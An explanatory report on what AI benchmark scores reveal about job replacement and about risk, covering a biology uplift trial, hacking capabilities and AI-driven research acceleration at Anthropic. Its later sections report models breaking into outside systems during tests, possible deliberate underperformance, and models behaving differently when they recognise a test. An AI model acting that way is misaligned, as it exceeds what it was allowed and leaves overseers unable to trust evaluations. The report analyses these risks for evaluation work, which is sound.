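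Grading costs also influence which tasks researchers choose. Paying experts to mark a thousand answers for every new model would be too expensive, so most benchmarks have answers that a program can check. That favours mathematics and coding, which receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort, according to research that Wan and colleagues cite, although the related occupations make up only 3.5% of US jobs. It also favours the simpler parts of other professions. In legal work, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor note that a program can easily check whether a model has sorted a request into the right area of law, but not whether a court filing uses a good strategy. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which mostly tests written knowledge of a kind that language models recall well.

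Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. They may buy practice tasks that resemble it or concentrate on the fields it covers. People in the industry call this "benchmaxxing". The score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

Adding benchmarks of paid work doesn't necessarily solve these problems. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model versions with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, were meant to represent professional work. A single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the four work benchmarks correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. An employer may therefore learn little from a model's good GDPval score that they couldn't have guessed from its score on a science exam.

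Zhu's second test was slightly more favourable to using several dimensions, which predicted scores on the work benchmarks a little better than one did. However, a different family of statistical methods reversed this result. Neither test compared the scores with anything outside the benchmarks, such as sales or hours worked. Zhu also cites a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what their designers claimed to measure.

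Benchmarks can also understate what models can do. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* points out that an agent may fail a task because a website requires proof that it is human. The article favours long, realistic projects that people examine in detail. In one, Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. One such success shows that a task is possible, but it doesn't give an employer an estimate of *w*, because nobody knows how often the model would succeed again.

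### What might predict better

Most proposals for better forecasts involve measuring something closer to the employer's decision. Lee wants machine-learning researchers to take up labour forecasting, and suggests testing whole workflows and organisations and later scoring forecasts against what happened to jobs. Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work are already close to a workflow test. Epoch expects more repeated case studies, and its favourite example is a real café that an AI agent owns and runs.

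The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper, also co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Under the formula, two models that both score 50% on a benchmark can have different effects on how long work takes. Suppose each succeeds on half of a company's seven-hour tasks, and checking takes four hours. One always succeeds on the same recognisable half, so staff can give it only those tasks and skip nearly all the checking, which cuts the average time per task to about 3.5 hours. The other fails unpredictably, so staff have to check everything, and the average rises to 7.5 hours.

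Narayanan and Kapoor prefer uplift studies, experiments that compare people who have AI help with people who don't on the same real task. The results reflect time spent on checking, even if nobody measures it separately. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, which surprised METR and other experts. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so an employer relying on that benchmark would have expected AI to make the developers faster.

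Uplift studies have limits too. They take months, so the model may be out of date before the results appear, and they usually test whether AI helps workers rather than whether it could replace them.

A forecast can also account for the harm mistakes would cause. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) had four language models rate 2,087 work activities for how well AI could do them and how much harm a failure would cause. The resulting index of exposure to automation runs from 0 to 1. It can't go above 0.3 if a failure could lead to serious litigation, and it is 0 if a failure could injure or kill someone. Data scientists scored about 0.70, while jobs caring for vulnerable people were rated as safe from automation. But the limits on risky work are assumptions, so the index was bound to rate dangerous work as safe from automation. Gao and Huang also used small, older models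 as raters and haven't tested the index against changes in employment.

Indexes that measure only exposure to AI, meaning how many of a job's tasks AI could affect, have a mixed record so far. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, found that since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, so exposure did not predict who would lose work. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind people can write down. A forecast that combined exposure with age and type of knowledge might therefore do better, but it would have to be tested on data from after 2026, because patterns found in past data often fail to hold in new data.

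There is little evidence yet that any of these measures predicts deployment better than a benchmark does. Wan and colleagues found that their occupation-specific tests predicted models' GDPval scores better than general benchmarks did, but GDPval is also a test, so this doesn't show that they predict deployment better. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* argues that lasting effects of language models would probably take years to appear in employment or productivity data, so a proper comparison will also take years.

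Usage and staffing data are also hard to interpret once they arrive. AI companies keep most usage records private, and Lee warns that labour shortages can lead employers to invest in AI. Radiology is a likely example, because hospitals that can't fill vacancies have a strong reason to buy software. A researcher might then find that the hospitals with the most AI were hiring the most radiologists, and wrongly conclude that the software had created the jobs.

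### Questions to ask about a claim of parity

Until better predictors exist, an employer or a student choosing a career can learn more from a parity claim by asking the questions below. Each comes with an example from 2026.

1. How much of the work could the employer use as delivered? In Epoch's November trial, Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average but didn't meet all of them on any task. By Epoch's standards for employees, *w* was 0 and not 0.82, so the model would save time only where staff could fix its work faster than they could do the task themselves.

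2. How long does checking take for someone who doesn't have the answer? In Surge AI's example of the condo sale, the agent's tax advice was correct but left out a deadline. To notice the omission, an accountant would have to work through the rules again, which is much of the job.

3. What had people already done before the test began? OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians outscored doctors on HealthBench Professional, but a clinic would still need someone to examine the patient and notice what belongs in the question.

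4. How soon would anyone notice a mistake? If Vara's software misses a cancer on a mammogram that no radiologist reads, the first sign may be a tumour that appears months later.

5. Has anyone tried it on live work? Doctronic has, and doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew a prescription. But an agreement rate doesn't include how long each check took, so it can't show how much of the doctors' time the system would save.

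6. Do people spend less time on each finished product? Anthropic's figures for September cover Claude's share of the company's code and the growth in code per engineer. Neither gives the number of engineer-hours behind each release, which is what a forecast of engineering jobs would need.

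## How to read a capability score as evidence of risk

To evaluate a model's dangers, developers and governments test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it could speed up AI research so much that people can't manage the consequences. Software beat radiologists on tests for years without replacing them, which might seem to suggest that a model that beats virologists on a test may not make anyone more dangerous either.

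AI has often matched professionals on tests without replacing them at work, which is reassuring about risk only if the obstacles that kept software from replacing radiologists would also keep a model from causing harm. Some of them would, but several of the strongest apply only to people who obey the law.

### Obstacles that stop a hospital but not a criminal

| Obstacle | Hospital replacing a radiologist | Criminal using a model | AI company using its own models |
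|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and payment rules | Strong | None | Weak |
| Liability for mistakes | Strong | None, apart from the risk of arrest | Weak for internal research |
| Trust | Patients have to accept the software | Irrelevant | Staff have to rely on the output |
| Cost of a failed attempt | High | Often low | Low if an experiment exposes the failure |
| Lack of practical skill | Small, staff are trained | Often large | Small, staff are experts |
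| Missing context | Common | Common, the target is unfamiliar | Less common |
| Unreliability on long tasks | Matters | Matters | Matters less, staff can step in |

Criminals can tolerate a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital. If an attack on a company's network works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries it on 100 companies has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. Failure can still harm the attacker if it attracts attention. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught, the attacker has only a one in three chance of succeeding before being caught.

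A criminal does not need a model that can do a whole job. A person who can manage every step of a crime except one may need help only with that step. Help with one step is less useful to a beginner, who can still fail at the others. If each of five steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole plan works about 8% of the time, and a model that makes one step certain raises this only to about 13%.

Criminals also face an obstacle that hospitals don't, because AI companies add safeguards to their released models to block dangerous uses.

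### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Language models outscore experts on several biology benchmarks, which test knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large uplift study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, to find out whether such models help beginners do laboratory work.

The study's 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. About half, chosen at random, could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The rest had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

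The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the study | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people finished, four with AI and five without, so this result is weak evidence about AI's effect in either direction. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a study with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a later analysis. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data make a tripling unlikely but are compatible with a doubling or no benefit.

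AI did seem to help people get further. A larger share of the AI group succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. For growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models were much less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials.

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Some of the AI group made little use of what the models could do, and 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. But heavier users had no more success growing cells than lighter users.

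This resembles the experiment in which members of the public consulted a chatbot about their symptoms and did not benefit from its knowledge. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead tested novices with AI help on eight biology benchmarks. Such a study can measure whether beginners can get a correct answer from a model, but the laboratory trial also required them to put that answer into practice.

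The trial's results don't transfer directly to a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. But the models date from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that 2025 models with high benchmark scores did not turn most amateurs into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about what a few skilled people could do with the models of late 2026.

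### Hacking

Hacking doesn't require the manual skill that lab biology does, and a hacker can often find out within seconds whether an attack has worked. Hacking benchmarks should therefore predict real ability better than biology benchmarks do.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write exploits, programs that take advantage of a known software flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months).

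Epoch was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain part of the rise. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

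*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that by June organisations were disclosing about 1,300 serious flaws a month, roughly 3.5 times the pre-Mythos record. These disclosures are evidence of what the models can do, but also that defenders are using them, because organisations usually disclose a flaw to get it fixed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to Epoch, the model completed one of these in three out of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. An attacker might accept a seven-in-ten failure rate that would make software unusable in a hospital. However, Quinn reports for the technology site Digit that AISI couldn't determine whether the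 model could break into a well-defended network.

Isaac Evans, who runs the security firm Semgrep, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm was out of proportion to what people knew about its use in the field, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed skilled people to direct such models and check their results. A criminal gang without such people would therefore gain less than a benchmark score implies, though a gang that already had them could do more with the same staff.

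Data on actual attacks are mixed so far. Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and again in September. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, reports no detectable increase. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, does show an increase:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
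|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks involving AI | 80 | 177 |
| Attacks in which AI did some of the attacking | 13 | 79 |

Both findings could be accurate, because an extra hundred attacks, mostly on organisations, would hardly affect a poll of the public. The database counts published reports, so it could overstate the increase if companies and journalists have become more likely to look for AI's part in an attack.

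Attacks might not rise much even if the models are capable, because safeguards may be blocking criminals, defenders may be fixing flaws first, or criminals may need more time to learn how to use the models. The September poll also came before researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol found two critical flaws in PHP, software that runs many websites. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that the fix came out more than six hours early, which could have let attackers study it before many sites had installed it.

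Models have also broken into real systems without a criminal asking them to, and in such cases a lack of skilled or willing criminals offers no protection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI agent under testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it would slow its development of new models.

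Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test records, found only three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January, but staff didn't discover it until August, when they found a set of records that the search had missed. If a developer can overlook a break-in by its own model for seven months, outsiders who count attacks by criminals will probably miss some too.

### Research inside an AI company

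AI research presents fewer obstacles than biology or hacking. The people using the models are experts who know what they want, and they can check many results by running an experiment.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice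 as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

The public evidence that the pace of progress has doubled comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also had evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

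A new benchmark from Epoch AI, InnovationEval, seems to point the other way. It tests whether the best models can automate AI research, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the short answer in October was "not yet".

The two findings are compatible, because models that can't automate research can still speed it up. METR studied a company where people and models work together. It also found that models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But a researcher with a good idea can test it much sooner if a model writes the code and runs the experiments.

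In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.) Progress comes partly from using more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If computing power normally accounts for between a third and a half of progress and its growth hasn't sped up, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

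Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of the labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and assumes that methods are improving 2 to 3 times as fast, which would take 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly 10 times as much labour.

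The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast rather than twice as fast, the same calculation gives only about three times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from the growth in Anthropic's code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. That calculation assumes a line of AI-written code is worth as much as an older, human-written one. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

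AI can speed up AI research without replacing any researchers. When radiologists became more productive, doctors ordered more scans, which protected radiologists' jobs. An AI company can likewise keep all its researchers and have them do more research. For people worried about how quickly AI is advancing, that extra research is the risk, so employment at AI companies could keep rising while the danger grows.

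### What a low score can rule out

If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, it can do that task under those conditions. The test can't measure how often people will use the model to cause harm, which also depends on how many people try, whether they can get access, and how good the defences are.

A low score is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time to show what it can do. The model may also have refused the task or deliberately performed badly.

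Suppose experts see a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. If a model with that skill would fail a hurried test half the time, a failure lowers the chance only to 11%. If it would fail a thorough test just 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 1%. The number of attempts also matters. A model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and a 1% success rate might be enough for a criminal who can easily retry.

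In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

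Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The limitations it lists include the possibility that they do have them, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could get a reassuring score that is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

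Even a correct judgment that a model is too weak to be dangerous soon goes out of date. If today's models are a year away from a dangerous ability at the current rate of progress, and that rate doubles, the judgment holds for only six months.

Testing for such limits is also getting harder. In June METR tried and failed to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software without help, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer show how far their abilities extend.

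Experts have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI's effects. The forecasters in the biology trial expected AI to more than double the share of beginners who finished, but it made no clear difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Neither dismissing high scores because radiologists had kept their jobs nor treating every high score as a sign of imminent harm would have led to the right judgment in both cases. The beginners lacked practical skill and could lose days to a failed attempt, while Anthropic's researchers had the skill and could often try again immediately.

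### How safety thresholds use this evidence

Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities so that the company can respond to warning signs before harm occurs. According to Cotra, the threshold for AI research is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

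In August Anthropic said in a public document that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

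Because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the index alone could not show whether progress had passed 2. The word "expect" in the policy lets the company act without settling that question. A threshold that required proof would probably trigger too late, especially if progress was speeding up.

Crossing a threshold doesn't mean harm is likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

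A precaution can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely, just as a 5% chance of cancer can justify a biopsy. A $10 million precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. Stopping all development would cost far more, so justifying it would take stronger evidence.

By this reasoning, Anthropic could sensibly restrict Mythos Preview before anyone knew whether criminals would succeed with it. The restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws, but it also kept the model from those outside the programme. Similarly, the biology trial doesn't justify removing safety filters from models, because it didn't rule out a doubling of beginners' success and didn't test experts.

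Thresholds are less reliable when the company that would face the consequences of crossing one also interprets the evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the models, which METR considered too small and imprecise to provide much evidence about risk. In the November assessment, METR could see far more of the company's data, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.
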